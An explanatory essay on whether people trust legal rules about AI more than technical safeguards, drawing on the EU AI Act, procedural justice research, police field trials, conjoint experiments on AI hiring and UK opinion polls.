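# Why people trust rules about AI more than technical safeguards

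## What counts as a rule, a technical safeguard and trust

Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions about people. To protect those people, legislators and regulators write legal rules, and engineers build technical safeguards. A common claim is that people trust the legal rules more. One proposed explanation comes from research on procedural justice, which is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision rather than the fairness of the result. According to this explanation, people trust laws more because a law can give them a hearing and a better algorithm can't. Testing the claim or the explanation requires clear definitions of the terms they use.

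Screening software often rejects a job application before any person has read it, as Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) note in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* An applicant rejected this way might suspect that the software marks down people like her. She has a choice of two remedies. The employer could replace the model with a bias-corrected one, which treats men and women more alike, and rerun her application. Or she could use a legal right to have a person review the application, and complain to a regulator if the employer refuses.

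Suppose she picks the human review. Several differences between the two remedies could explain her choice, so it doesn't show that she trusts law more than engineering. The review is backed by law, carried out by a person and limited to her own application. The correction is backed only by the employer's word, uses software to rescore her, and changes how the model treats everybody, including applicants who never complain. She might not care about the law and just want a person to read her CV, in which case she would be equally happy with a review the employer offered voluntarily. Much of the difficulty in this field is separating the effects of these differences.

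### Legal rules

A legal rule is a binding requirement, prohibition or right that a public authority can enforce. A company's published principles are not legal rules, even when they are strictly worded. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains most of the main types of legal rule.

The bluntest kind of rule is a ban. Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids certain AI systems for manipulation, exploitation, social control or surveillance. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that another ban, on AI practices that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, was approved in June 2026.

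A safety standard allows a system onto the market if it meets certain conditions. The Act classifies certain recruitment systems as "high-risk" and requires human oversight of them. The same June 2026 regulation delayed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027, so a job applicant in late 2026 can't yet rely on them.

Some rules give individuals rights they can invoke. Article 86 of the Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets people demand a clear explanation of the role certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making,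 including profiling* entitles people not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions for express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Where an employer relies on consent or contract, the applicant keeps a right to human intervention and to contest the outcome, as in the second remedy in the example.

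Regulation can also mean a regulator, a body with the power to investigate and penalise. A regulator provides accountability, which means that an identifiable party must answer for a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Rules in the same law can have different enforcers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the 2026 amendments expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU's central body for AI. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the power to enforce the Act's bans as scattered among many authorities, sometimes several within one country. Somebody who tells a pollster that AI needs "regulation" might be thinking of any or none of these things.

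### Technical safeguards

A technical safeguard is a measure that developers or operators build into an AI system, or run on it, to make it fairer or safer. For software that sorts people, the basic tool is a fairness metric, a number that compares the system's results across groups, such as the shares of qualified women and qualified men it rejects. Bias correction means changing the training data, the model or its outputs to narrow a gap between groups.

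The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts safeguards for general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, by when they operate. During development, companies remove harmful material from training data. They also do safety training, in which developers train the model towards answers that human raters score highly, or write attacks on the model and train it to resist them. Once the system is in use, operators monitor it, for instance with filters that block dangerous requests and replies, or programs that scan the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Other tools, such as watermarks, help outsiders recognise AI-generated content after it has spread. Alongside all of this, testers look for failures before the public encounters them.

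An ordinary user can see almost none of it. The applicant in the example cannot check whether the corrected model is fairer, or to whom, so she has to decide whose word to trust.

### Measures that are both

In practice, rules and technical safeguards often overlap. Human oversight, for example, is both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the "human in the loop", a person who can oversee and override the system, in its table of technical safeguards, and the AI Act makes human oversight of recruitment software a legal duty.

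New York City's Local Law 144 is another mixture of rule and technical safeguard. It requires employers who use certain hiring software to obtain a bias audit, a statistical comparison of groups, and to tell candidates how to request an alternative process. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the implementing rules do not require employers to provide that alternative. Law can also permit a technical measure without requiring it. According to Orrick, the 2026 EU amendments widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

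What a measure does and who can compel it are separate questions. A bias audit involves the same calculations whether a company volunteers for it or a statute requires it. An independent audit, carried out by a body the company does not control, is also possible with or without a statute. The best test of whether people value legal rules as such would therefore keep the measure the same and vary only its legal backing. Comparing a voluntary correction with a mandatory human review, as the applicant had to, mixes the effect of the measure with the effect of its legal backing.

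### Trust and its neighbours

Trust is the willingness to rely on a system or institution whose conduct one cannot fully check. *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (Choung, David and Seberger, 2023) traces this definition to research on trust between people, in particular a much-cited 1998 formulation. In that formulation, people who trust accept being vulnerable because they expect the other side to behave well. The paper also lists the usual grounds for trusting someone, which are ability, benevolence (good intentions towards others) and integrity. For technology, researchers have translated these into functionality, helpfulness and reliability. The translation is a little awkward because a machine has no intentions, though the company behind it does.

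Trustworthiness is whether the system or institution deserves to be relied on. People can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences, found that researchers often confuse the two concepts. Some papers measured users' opinions on rating scales, some measured how often participants went along with the AI's answer, and others measured the system's accuracy, which are three different quantities. Of the 43 papers, 34 gave no explicit procedure for verifying or validating what they had measured.

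Going along with a system is an especially unreliable measure of trust. Our applicant relied on the screening software when she sent it her application, but she may have had no other way to apply. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) notes that reviews of the field warn against treating reliance as a direct measure of trust.

Surveys usually use "trust" to mean a set of beliefs about AI's qualities. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a survey of American attitudes, built its trust index from respondents' agreement that AI will be accurate, benefit most people and be safe to use. A separate scale measured how willing respondents were to depend on AI's decisions or share personal information with it. By the definition above, the second scale comes closer to measuring trust, while the index measures *perceived* trustworthiness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*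 (2026) points out that users may misjudge how trustworthy a system is.

Trust in AI, in the companies that make it and in the government that regulates it are separate attitudes. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured all three. It averaged three questions to measure trust in government, but acknowledges that two of them may instead measure how competent people think the government is at regulating AI.

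Three further attitudes often pass for trust:

- Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people should accept its decisions. Wang and colleagues asked job seekers about the legitimacy of AI hiring separately from their intention to apply, because someone who needs a job may apply through a system they consider illegitimate.
- Comfort with AI is a feeling of ease about its use in some setting. It can rest on familiarity, or on never having thought about the matter.
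- Support for regulation is the wish for binding public rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured it by asking people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7, with a separate question on whether AI is more of an opportunity or a risk.

Support for regulation is especially easy to mistake for trust. A person may want strict laws on AI because they trust neither the technology nor its makers, and may also doubt that the government will enforce those laws. High support for regulation can therefore coexist with very little trust in the technology, its makers or the government.

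### Three claims in one

The idea that people trust rules about AI more than technical safeguards therefore contains three claims, and they can be true or false independently.

The *demand* claim is that people want legal rules for AI. A poll of a representative sample can settle it, at least for the wording the pollster chose. The claim doesn't compare legal rules with technical safeguards. People who want laws may want safety testing just as much, and a poll with no question about testing can't show whether they do.

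The *preference* claim is that people want legal rules more than technical measures. Testing this requires asking the same respondents about both and, ideally, making them give up some of one to get more of the other. Showing that 80% of one sample want a law and 70% of another want bias testing wouldn't be enough, since most people could want both and the questions may have differed in many ways.

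The *trust* claim is that a legal rule makes people more willing to rely on AI. Testing this causal claim requires comparing people who know of a rule with otherwise similar people who don't, or comparing the same people before and after a law passes. Asking respondents whether a law *would* reassure them is weaker evidence, because people aren't especially good at predicting their own reactions. A law might even unsettle them by making them think there was something to worry about. Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret, because countries with more AI law also differ in wealth, experience with AI and how far citizens already trust the state.

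### How polls, vignettes and conjoint experiments work

In a multiple-choice poll, everyone gets the same question and a fixed list of answers. If the sample resembles the population, the share of respondents choosing each answer will match the population's, within a margin of error. The weak point is the list, because if four of the five measures offered are laws, a law will probably come top. Respondents can also favour every safeguard without deciding which they would give up.

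In a vignette experiment, respondents read a short story and rate how far they trust the process it describes. Half of them, chosen at random, might read that the employer has corrected its model for bias, and the other half that the rejected applicant can demand a human review. Because the stories are assigned at random, a difference in average ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the stories, but it could come from any part of them. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2013) identifies this as the limit of classical survey experiments, which can't show which part of a description mattered when several parts differ. A researcher can reduce the problem by changing a single phrase, so that one group reads "the employer offers a human review" and the other "the law requires the employer to offer a human review".

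Hainmueller and his co-authors brought a different solution, the conjoint experiment, into political science. Respondents choose between options described by several features, and the researcher varies every feature at random. Wang and colleagues ran one with 1,919 American job seekers, who each made eight choices between two hiring systems. In one sample task, System A let the AI decide alone, wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. System B let a human decide after a suggestion from the AI, wrongly rejected about 30% and gave a meaningful explanation. Respondents chose the system they would prefer to be evaluated by, which put them in the position of decision subjects, the people a decision is about. Many earlier studies had asked observers to judge decisions about others.

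The usual result of such an experiment is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE: how much one feature changes the probability that people choose an option, averaged over the other features. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose hiring systems vary in only two ways, and respondents choose each type of system this often:

| | Bias-corrected model | Uncorrected model |
|---|---|---|
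| Legal right to human review | 64% | 56% |
| No such right | 46% | 34% |

With a corrected model, adding the right raises the chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points (from 46% to 64%). With an uncorrected model it adds 22 points. If both kinds of model are equally common, the AMCE of the right is the average, 20 points. The same sum along the rows gives bias correction an AMCE of 10 points. In the notation of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), the general form is

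$$\text{AMCE} = E\left[\bar{Y}(\ell, A_{-j}) - \bar{Y}(\ell_0, A_{-j})\right]$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the probability of being chosen, $\ell$ and $\ell_0$ are the two versions of the feature under study (right, no right), and $A_{-j}$ stands for all the other features, over which the average runs.

An AMCE combines how many people favour a feature with how strongly they feel about it, so an AMCE of 20 points does not mean that 20% of people, or a majority, want the right to review. Suppose 40 applicants in 100 always choose a system with the right. The other 60 mildly dislike it because it slows things down, and they let it decide their choice only when the two systems are equal on bias correction. If the two features vary at random as before, the AMCE of the right is plus 5 points, although most of the applicants would rather not have it.

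The invented table also doesn't prove that people prefer law to engineering. The 10 points for bias correction depend on how large a correction respondents had in mind, and a more impressive one might have scored 30. The wording of the legal features matters too. In the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, the screen listed human re-review after a rejection and an independent bias audit as "available" or "not available". Respondents couldn't tell from either label whether a law required the feature or the employer had chosen to offer it.

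## Procedural justice: why people care how a decision is made

A rejected job applicant who asks for a human review might want a different result, or she might mainly want somebody to read her application and take it seriously. Psychologists have argued for fifty years about how much each motive matters, first studying courtrooms, then workplaces and the police. Most of the evidence comes from those settings, so applying it to AI takes care.

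### Control over the process

The field dates from *Procedural Justice* (1975), in which the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker reported experiments on settling disputes. They distinguished decision control, the power to determine the result, from process control, the power to choose and present the evidence that someone else will use to determine it. In arbitration, for instance, the two sides have process control and the arbitrator has decision control.

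Many of their experiments compared two styles of trial. In the adversarial style of American and English courts, each side's lawyer presents its own evidence. In the inquisitorial style, which is more common in continental Europe, the court does most of the investigating. In one experiment, students playing a business game were accused of spying on a rival firm, and a mock trial decided whether they were guilty. Students rated the adversarial trial as fairer whether they won or lost.

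Even people who lose care how the decision was made. Thibaut and Walker explained this by arguing that people want process control because they expect it to lead to fair results. Someone who presents her own evidence can make sure the judge hears the facts that help her, even if she then loses. In this instrumental account of procedural justice, people value a procedure because it improves or corrects results.

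Robert Folger (1977), in *Distributive and Procedural Justice*, called the chance to state one's views "voice". He took the word from the economist Albert Hirschman, who had contrasted voice (complaining to an organisation) with exit (leaving it). Wang and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI hiring, where appealing against a rejection is a form of voice and opting out of automated screening is a form of exit. In Folger's experiment, a manager set the workers' pay, and only some of the workers could tell the manager what they thought of it. Later experiments by Folger and others found that voice usually makes people more content with what they get, which became known as the "fair process effect". But people who speak up, get the same poor deal and suspect that nobody listened can end up angrier than people who never had a say.

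### Six criteria for a fair procedure

Voice is only one feature of a fair procedure. Gerald Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, proposed six criteria that people use to judge one:

- Consistency: the same rules apply to everyone, and they don't change from week to week.
- Bias suppression: the decision-maker has no personal stake in the result and no prejudice about it.
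- Accuracy: the decision rests on good information.
- Correctability: there is a way to change or reverse a bad decision.
- Representativeness: the process takes account of the concerns of everyone it affects.
- Ethicality: the process respects basic moral standards, so it doesn't rely on deception or spying, for example.

Software could do rather well on the first three of Leventhal's criteria. A screening model applies the same formula to every CV on a given day, which most tired recruiters can't do. Bias correction is an attempt to suppress bias, and testing is partly a check on accuracy. Engineering can therefore provide some of the procedural justice Leventhal had in mind, so laws are not its only source.

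Correctability and representativeness are harder to build into a model. They require someone with the power to receive complaints and act on them. A company can arrange that voluntarily, but it can also stop whenever complaints become expensive. A legal right to contest a decision is harder to withdraw.

### Respect and standing

In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation of why procedure matters. People care about their place in the groups they belong to, and they learn about it from how the group's authorities treat them. A judge who listens to a defendant instead of looking at the clock shows her that she counts as a full member of the community. In this relational account, people value a procedure because it shows them respect and standing, whatever the result.

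Tyler and Lind (1992), in *A Relational Model of Authority in Groups*, named three things that people look for in an authority: neutrality, trustworthy motives and recognition of their standing. In the version that Tyler's later work made standard, voice joins the list and standing becomes respect. The four elements are then:

- voice, the chance to state one's case before those who decide
- neutrality, which means deciding by consistent, open rules and facts
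- respect, which includes both politeness and regard for people's rights
- trustworthy motives, which means that the authority sincerely tries to do right by the people it deals with.

Lind and Tyler concluded that procedure has especially strong effects on attitudes towards institutions and authorities. Satisfaction with a particular result depends more on the result itself. A rejected applicant might therefore be just as disappointed after a fair process as after an unfair one, but think better of the employer.

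The relational account also depends on the authority representing a group that the person cares about. A court or a police force represents the community. A software company on another continent less clearly represents anyone, and a polite explanation from its chatbot may do little for a user's sense of standing. If so, the relational account implies that public law has an advantage over company procedures, though this extends the theory beyond what the classic experiments tested.

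Tyler's four elements leave out accountability, partly because they describe how an authority behaves during an encounter, while accountability concerns what can happen to the authority afterwards. Leventhal's correctability rule is similar to accountability, but an appeal can reverse a decision without anyone having to answer for it.

Accountability has a larger role in fairness theory, a separate theory of workplace fairness that Cropanzano et al. (2001) review. In this theory, people call a bad result unjust when they can hold somebody responsible for it. They have to believe that things would have gone better otherwise, that somebody could have acted differently, and that this person should have. Automated decisions make it hard to tell who could or should have acted differently. When software rejects a job applicant, the recruiter can blame the software, the vendor can blame the recruiter's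 settings, and the applicant doesn't know who should have done what. If a law makes the employer answerable, she knows whom to hold responsible.

Besides the instrumental and relational accounts, Cropanzano et al. list a "moral virtues" account, in which people care about fairness because it is right, even when they gain neither a better result nor recognition. This might explain why someone who will never apply for a job through AI screening would still want rules for it.

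### Voice that comes too late

The instrumental and relational accounts are hard to separate because most real procedures offer both influence and respect. A hearing gives the applicant a chance to change the decision and shows that the employer takes her seriously. If she likes hearings, either account can explain why.

People might want a voice in a decision because it can change the result or because it shows them respect. To separate these motives, a researcher has to let people speak after the decision is final. Being heard then should still matter to them if they want voice for the respect it shows, but not if they want it only to influence the result.

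In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), students drew up class schedules, and an experimenter set a target for how many they had to complete. One group gave their opinions before the experimenter set the target. A second group could give their opinions only after hearing the target, when it was too late to change it. A third group had no chance to comment.

The students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure as fairest, followed by those who spoke after it, and then those who had no voice. The researchers also asked the students how much control they felt they had. Feelings of control explained only part of why having a voice made the procedure seem fairer.

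This result supports both accounts. The gap between early and late voice is roughly what influence adds, and the gap between late voice and silence is what being heard adds by itself. The students in the second group may have hoped to influence a later target, but some of that hope should have shown up in their measured feelings of control. A more serious limit is that little was at stake. A student who has to draw up class schedules may enjoy being consulted, but someone who has lost a job offer and learns that her comments can't affect it may feel mocked, which is the backfire that Folger's line of work identified.

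Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a laboratory experiment that favours the instrumental account. Participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to charity. By default, the recipient was chosen at random from a list of ten organisations, but participants could pay to switch to a system in which their votes influenced the choice. The more influence a system gave them, the more they would pay for it, and the more honestly they paid their tax.

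Engel concludes that participants were buying influence to send the money where they wanted it, rather than out of a taste for participation. The experimenters had also asked them which organisations they expected others to favour, and most correctly expected the popular choices to be ones they found acceptable themselves. The experiment never offered voice without influence, though, so it doesn't contradict the finding about late voice. It shows that people given real influence care a lot about how it affects the outcome.

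### Procedure as a guide for people who can't judge the result

During the 1990s Lind and the Dutch psychologist Kees van den Bos developed another explanation, fairness heuristic theory. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. According to the theory, cooperating with an authority can benefit you but also gives it a chance to exploit you. You usually can't check whether it deserves trust, but you can see how it treats you, so you judge it by that.

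The same shortcut helps people judge results. To judge whether your pay is fair, you would want to know what your colleagues earn. In *How do I judge my outcome*, Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997) told some participants what another person had received and did not tell others. Participants who knew the other person's outcome mostly judged their own by comparing the two. Those who didn't know found the same outcome fairer and more satisfying if they had been given a say beforehand.

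In *When Do We Need Procedural Fairness?*, Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind (1998) told participants that an authority was trustworthy, told them it was untrustworthy, or told them nothing about it. Having a voice in the decision mattered most to the participants who were told nothing. Those who already knew whether the authority was trustworthy had less need to judge it by the fairness of its procedures.

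Misplaced trust is also riskier when the authority has more power. *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects* uses fairness heuristic theory to argue that unfair procedures damage people's trust most when the authority has a lot of power over them.

The applicant facing AI screening can't check the software or see how it treated similar candidates, so she can't judge the result or the company. A report that the developer has equalised error rates between groups would help only if she understood the metric and believed the developer. But she can easily see whether anyone told her about the software, gave her reasons or offered her a way to object. The theory therefore predicts that these visible features will have a large effect on her trust and that the technical report will have a small one.

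This prediction concerns what people can see and understand, so it isn't specific to law. An appeal offered voluntarily is as visible as one required by law. An applicant could also use a technical safeguard as a cue if someone they trust vouched for it in plain words. The effect should be smaller among people who have already made up their minds about AI companies, as it was for participants who knew whether to trust the authority.

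The shortcut can also lead to the wrong answer. An employer with a courteous appeals process and a badly biased model could win more trust than one with a good model and no appeals. Robert MacCoun, a psychologist and legal scholar, has warned that authorities can exploit this.

### Good and bad outcomes

A fair procedure usually makes a large difference to people who get a bad outcome and a smaller one to people who get a good outcome. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld (1996) found this pattern in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, a review of results from 45 separate samples covering events such as layoffs, pay decisions and court cases. The person hired for a job rarely asks how the employer made the decision, but a rejected applicant wants to know whether the process was fair, partly because a fair process suggests she will do better another time.

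The pattern fits the fact that only people with bad outcomes use rights of appeal. It also suggests that satisfied users will show less interest in AI procedures when surveyed than people whom AI has turned down.

In three studies, reported in *Trust in decision-making authorities dictates the form of the interactive relationship*, Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues found that this pattern depends on how much people already trust the authority. People with high trust showed the usual pattern, reacting especially negatively when a bad outcome came with an unfair procedure. People with low trust reacted especially positively when a good outcome came with a fair procedure, but their views changed little if the outcome was bad or the procedure unfair. Bianchi and colleagues attribute both reactions to surprise, because people don't expect a trusted authority to fail on both counts or a distrusted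 one to succeed on both.

This matters for AI because many people start with low trust in the companies. A right of appeal may do less to console a distrustful applicant who loses than Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review implies. She expected to lose, so a bad result may seem like more of the same even if the process looks fair. *General Views and Encounter-Specific Information* (2026), a vignette experiment about police encounters, offers more hopeful evidence. The worse people's general view of the police was, the more an officer's fair treatment affected their judgement of the encounter. But the experiment measured how fair the encounter seemed, and people can find an encounter fair while still resenting the result.

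A fair procedure can even make a bad result more painful. *High procedural fairness*, a paper on how decisions affect people's opinion of themselves, explains this effect through attribution, or what people believe caused an outcome. A rejected applicant can blame a sloppy process, but if the process was careful and fair, she has to consider that she wasn't good enough. She may then lose confidence in herself even though she trusts the employer more.

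### Trials on roads and streets

Laboratory experiments can show that voice affects people's ratings in the short term. Criminologists have studied whether fair treatment also changes people's views of a real institution, mainly the police.

In the Queensland Community Engagement Trial, Australian police ran 60 roadblocks for random breath tests between December 2009 and June 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 30 of them to the usual procedure, in which an officer gave brief instructions and the test took less than 20 seconds. At the other 30, officers followed a longer script built on Tyler's four elements. According to *CrimeSolutions' Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, they told drivers that the stop was random (neutrality), said they were worried about deaths from drink-driving (trustworthy motives), asked for suggestions about policing (voice) and thanked drivers at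 the end (respect). Their training was a ten-minute briefing before each shift.

This design isolated procedure well because nearly all the drivers had the same outcome. They passed the test and drove on. The researchers handed out 21,000 questionnaires and got 2,762 back. Drivers who had heard the script rated the police as fairer. In *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012) reported a small effect on satisfaction (0.18 standard deviations) and a tiny effect on drivers' reported compliance with the officers (0.07).

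The trial's best-known result is that 17.4% of the drivers who heard the script said the stop had changed their views of the police, compared with 12.5% of the other drivers. But the question allowed only "yes" or "no", so, as CrimeSolutions points out, the answers don't show whether those views had improved. The response rate of 13.2% is another weakness, since drivers annoyed at the longer stop may have thrown the questionnaire away.

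*Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* reports a Scottish replication that did not repeat the Queensland success. Twenty road policing units took part during the winter of 2013–14. Officers in the experimental group had to include a set of key messages in each stop and hand out a leaflet. Drivers' trust in those officers and their satisfaction fell relative to the control group, while their general trust in the police and their view of police legitimacy didn't change detectably. Only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires came back, so the evidence is weak.

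The Scottish researchers had noticed before the trial that many officers already explained the stop and chatted with drivers, often because the drivers were nervous. The checklist therefore added less than the script had in Queensland, where the standard stop involved almost no conversation. This could explain why the checklist brought no benefit, but it can't by itself explain why it did harm. A plausible guess is that a compulsory list of messages made good officers sound less sincere. If so, adding a paragraph of considerate text to an AI system's rejections could also make the system seem less fair.

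A later American trial trained officers more thoroughly. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) studied 40 high-crime street segments, or "hot spots", in each of Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. The researchers randomly assigned half of these 120 hot spots to officers with special training. Of the 28 officers, half received 40 hours of instruction in the four elements, including role-play, and the other half received only a short course on policing hot spots. The patrols lasted nine months in each city.

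Observers who didn't know which officers had received the training rode along on 129 shifts. They saw the trained officers give people more voice, act more neutrally and show more respect. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime at their hot spots fell by 14% relative to the others. The researchers then surveyed residents:

| Residents' view | Effect of training, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
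|---|---|---|
| Police harass or mistreat people here | −0.47 | Yes |
| Police use too much force here | −0.34 | Yes |
| Police act in a procedurally just way | +0.10 | No |
| Police are legitimate, on this block | −0.11 | No |
| Police are legitimate, citywide | +0.11 | No |

So residents noticed less abuse but didn't come to see the police as more legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings don't support the standard model, in which fair treatment produces legitimacy. They add that the null result may be due to other officers continuing to answer emergency calls in the same streets. The trained officers provided only about half of the police time there.

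The third row of the table complicates their conclusion. Residents' ratings of procedural justice barely moved, so the trial could show little about what happens to legitimacy when people come to see the police as fairer. It does show that the public may not notice when police act more fairly. Employers and regulators could easily have the same problem with AI, since they can improve a procedure a great deal without most people finding out.

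### Does fair procedure cause legitimacy?

More than a hundred studies have found that people who think the police act fairly also tend to think them legitimate, but researchers disagree about why. Fair treatment might create legitimacy, but people who already respect the police might also be more inclined to see them as fair. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* traces the same argument to research on the US Supreme Court around 1990, when Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski disagreed with James Gibson about which way the influence ran, a question that survey correlations couldn't settle.

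Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, are the best-known sceptics. Their main objection is that people's opinions of the police come from a lifetime of family, community and historical influences, so one or two encounters are unlikely to shift them much. They still think the police should treat people fairly for its own sake. *The limits of procedural justice* makes the related argument that decades of research have found an association between fairness and cooperation, but little evidence that deliberate attempts at fairness will improve cooperation. Tyler replies that experiments in other settings, together with the police research, already justify reform.

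*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a systematic review of 28 studies of police interventions. In that review, training raised the odds that people reported fair treatment by a factor of 1.47 and the odds that they reported satisfaction or confidence by 1.75. The factor for legitimacy was similar, at 1.58, but it came from only seven evaluations and was too uncertain to rule out chance, so the review didn't establish whether training affects legitimacy.

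Outside policing, Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found experimentally that a fair procedure increased participants' trust in judges and made them less inclined to protest the ruling. The effect on trust was weaker among people who blamed their result on external causes. A job applicant who blames her rejection on a bad job market might likewise pay less attention to how the employer treated her.

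Vignette experiments about imaginary police officers are a cheaper way to test cause and effect. Nivette, Nägel and Stan (2024), in *The use of experimental vignettes in studying police procedural justice*, reviewed 20 publications of this kind. People's attitudes improved fairly consistently when officers showed several elements of fairness at once, but results for single elements, including voice, were mixed. These mixed results weaken the case for crediting voice in particular, and they suggest caution about expecting a large gain in AI studies that add only one procedural feature.

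Random assignment doesn't rule out every other explanation. People who read a story about a rude officer may also imagine a rougher neighbourhood or a driver who has done something wrong, although the story mentions neither. If they then rate the police as less legitimate, the rudeness might not be the reason. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025) checked for this with placebo tests, which are questions about details that the story left out and that the officer's manner shouldn't affect. In a sample of 2,003 American adults, better treatment went with higher legitimacy but had no clear effect on whether people would comply. The placebo tests and people's written answers cast doubt on how much of the legitimacy result came from the treatment.

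A Dutch replication, *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026), ran into the same problem. Many respondents said they would trust and obey the officer because that is what people in their society do, and the officer's behaviour mattered little. Similarly, a person who says that a legal right of appeal makes her trust an AI system may be expressing a general confidence in the law that she would also have expressed about food safety or banking.

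There is good evidence that fair treatment makes people feel more fairly treated in that encounter, though clumsy attempts can fail, as one did in Scotland. The evidence that fair treatment raises the legitimacy of the whole institution is much weaker. A good appeals process might therefore improve how an applicant feels about her own rejection by an AI system but do very little for her trust in AI hiring.

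### Rival predictions for AI

The three accounts agree that procedure matters but disagree about when. Applied to an AI system that makes decisions about people, they predict roughly the following:

| Change | Instrumental account | Relational account | Fairness heuristic theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes fewer mistakes | People value an appeal less | People value an appeal about as much as before | People value an appeal less only if they can tell that the model has improved |
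| Appeals almost never succeed | An appeal is worth little | An appeal is still worth something, unless it looks like a sham | An appeal reassures people until they learn how rarely it works |
| The developer corrects the model for bias | People welcome it if they believe it works | It does little for people's sense of standing | It has little effect unless someone they trust explains it |
| A law requires a human review that was previously voluntary | The review is worth more if the law makes it more reliable | The review is worth more because people have it by right | The review is worth more if the law is a sign that they can trust it |

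All three accounts can predict a preference for legal rules, as the last row shows, so evidence of that preference wouldn't be enough to determine which account is correct. It also wouldn't show that people are indifferent to engineering. On the instrumental account, someone who now prefers a right of appeal to a bias-corrected model could come to prefer the model if it became accurate enough and she had good reason to believe it was.

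The first row is more useful because the accounts differ on whether people want an appeal more when the system makes more errors. In the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, the value of an appeal changed little as errors rose.

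## What polls and choice experiments show people want

In late 2024, researchers showed 3,513 UK residents a list of eight measures and asked which, if any, would make them more comfortable with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* reports that laws came first, at 72%, procedures for appealing against AI decisions came second, at 65%, and 61% of people chose information about how a system had made a decision about them. Few other polls have put legal rules and anything like a technical safeguard on the same list.

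The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They drew the sample from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random, and 62% of those invited took part, a high rate for a modern poll. They also recruited extra people with low incomes, weak digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, because surveys often reach too few people in these groups.

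### The eight options

The National Centre for Social Research's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the same survey, lists all eight options, and respondents could tick as many as they liked. In the table, "if required" means that the measure is a legal rule only if a law requires someone to provide it.

| Option | Legal rule? | Technical safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations that ban some uses and guide the rest | Yes | Only if the law demands one |
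| A government regulator's assurance that the AI is acceptable | Usually | Partly, if the regulator relies on tests |
| A clear procedure for appealing to a human specialist | If required | No |
| Specific information on how AI made a decision about you | If required | Partly, since the system has to supply it |
| General explanations of how AI systems work | If required | No |
| More human involvement and control | If required | Partly, if a person can override the system |
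| Safe and secure personal information | If required | Partly, since it takes both software and careful staff |
| Regular evaluation to make sure the AI doesn't discriminate | If required | Yes, whoever does the evaluating |

No option was purely technical. Regular evaluation for discrimination comes closest, because testing is a technical safeguard, but respondents could just as easily have pictured a regulator's inspector doing it as a company engineer. The list did not include a bias-corrected model, safety training or software that makes fewer mistakes.

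Appeals came second at 65%, so laws still led the discrimination check by at least seven percentage points. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports that in the survey's first round, two years earlier, laws ranked first of seven options at 62%, followed by appeals (59%), the security of personal information (56%) and explanations of how AI works (54%). Monitoring for discrimination, more human involvement and approval by a government regulator each drew between 38% and 53%.

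This is evidence for the preference claim, that people want legal rules more than technical measures. But the question favored laws, because a law that bans some uses of AI and guides all the others could deliver nearly everything else on the list. A woman who worries that hiring software marks down women might tick "laws" because she wants somebody to make employers test it. Laws would then come top even if most people valued them only as a way to get the technical work done.

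The lower support for regulators is harder to explain. Among people with left-wing views, 76% chose laws and 58% chose a regulator's assurance. Among people with right-wing views, the figures were 70% and 55%. If people chose laws because they trusted public authority, a regulator's approval should have been nearly as popular. The figures fit two explanations. People may trust a rule more than the official who applies it, or they may have understood approval as a single check at the start and law as continuing protection.

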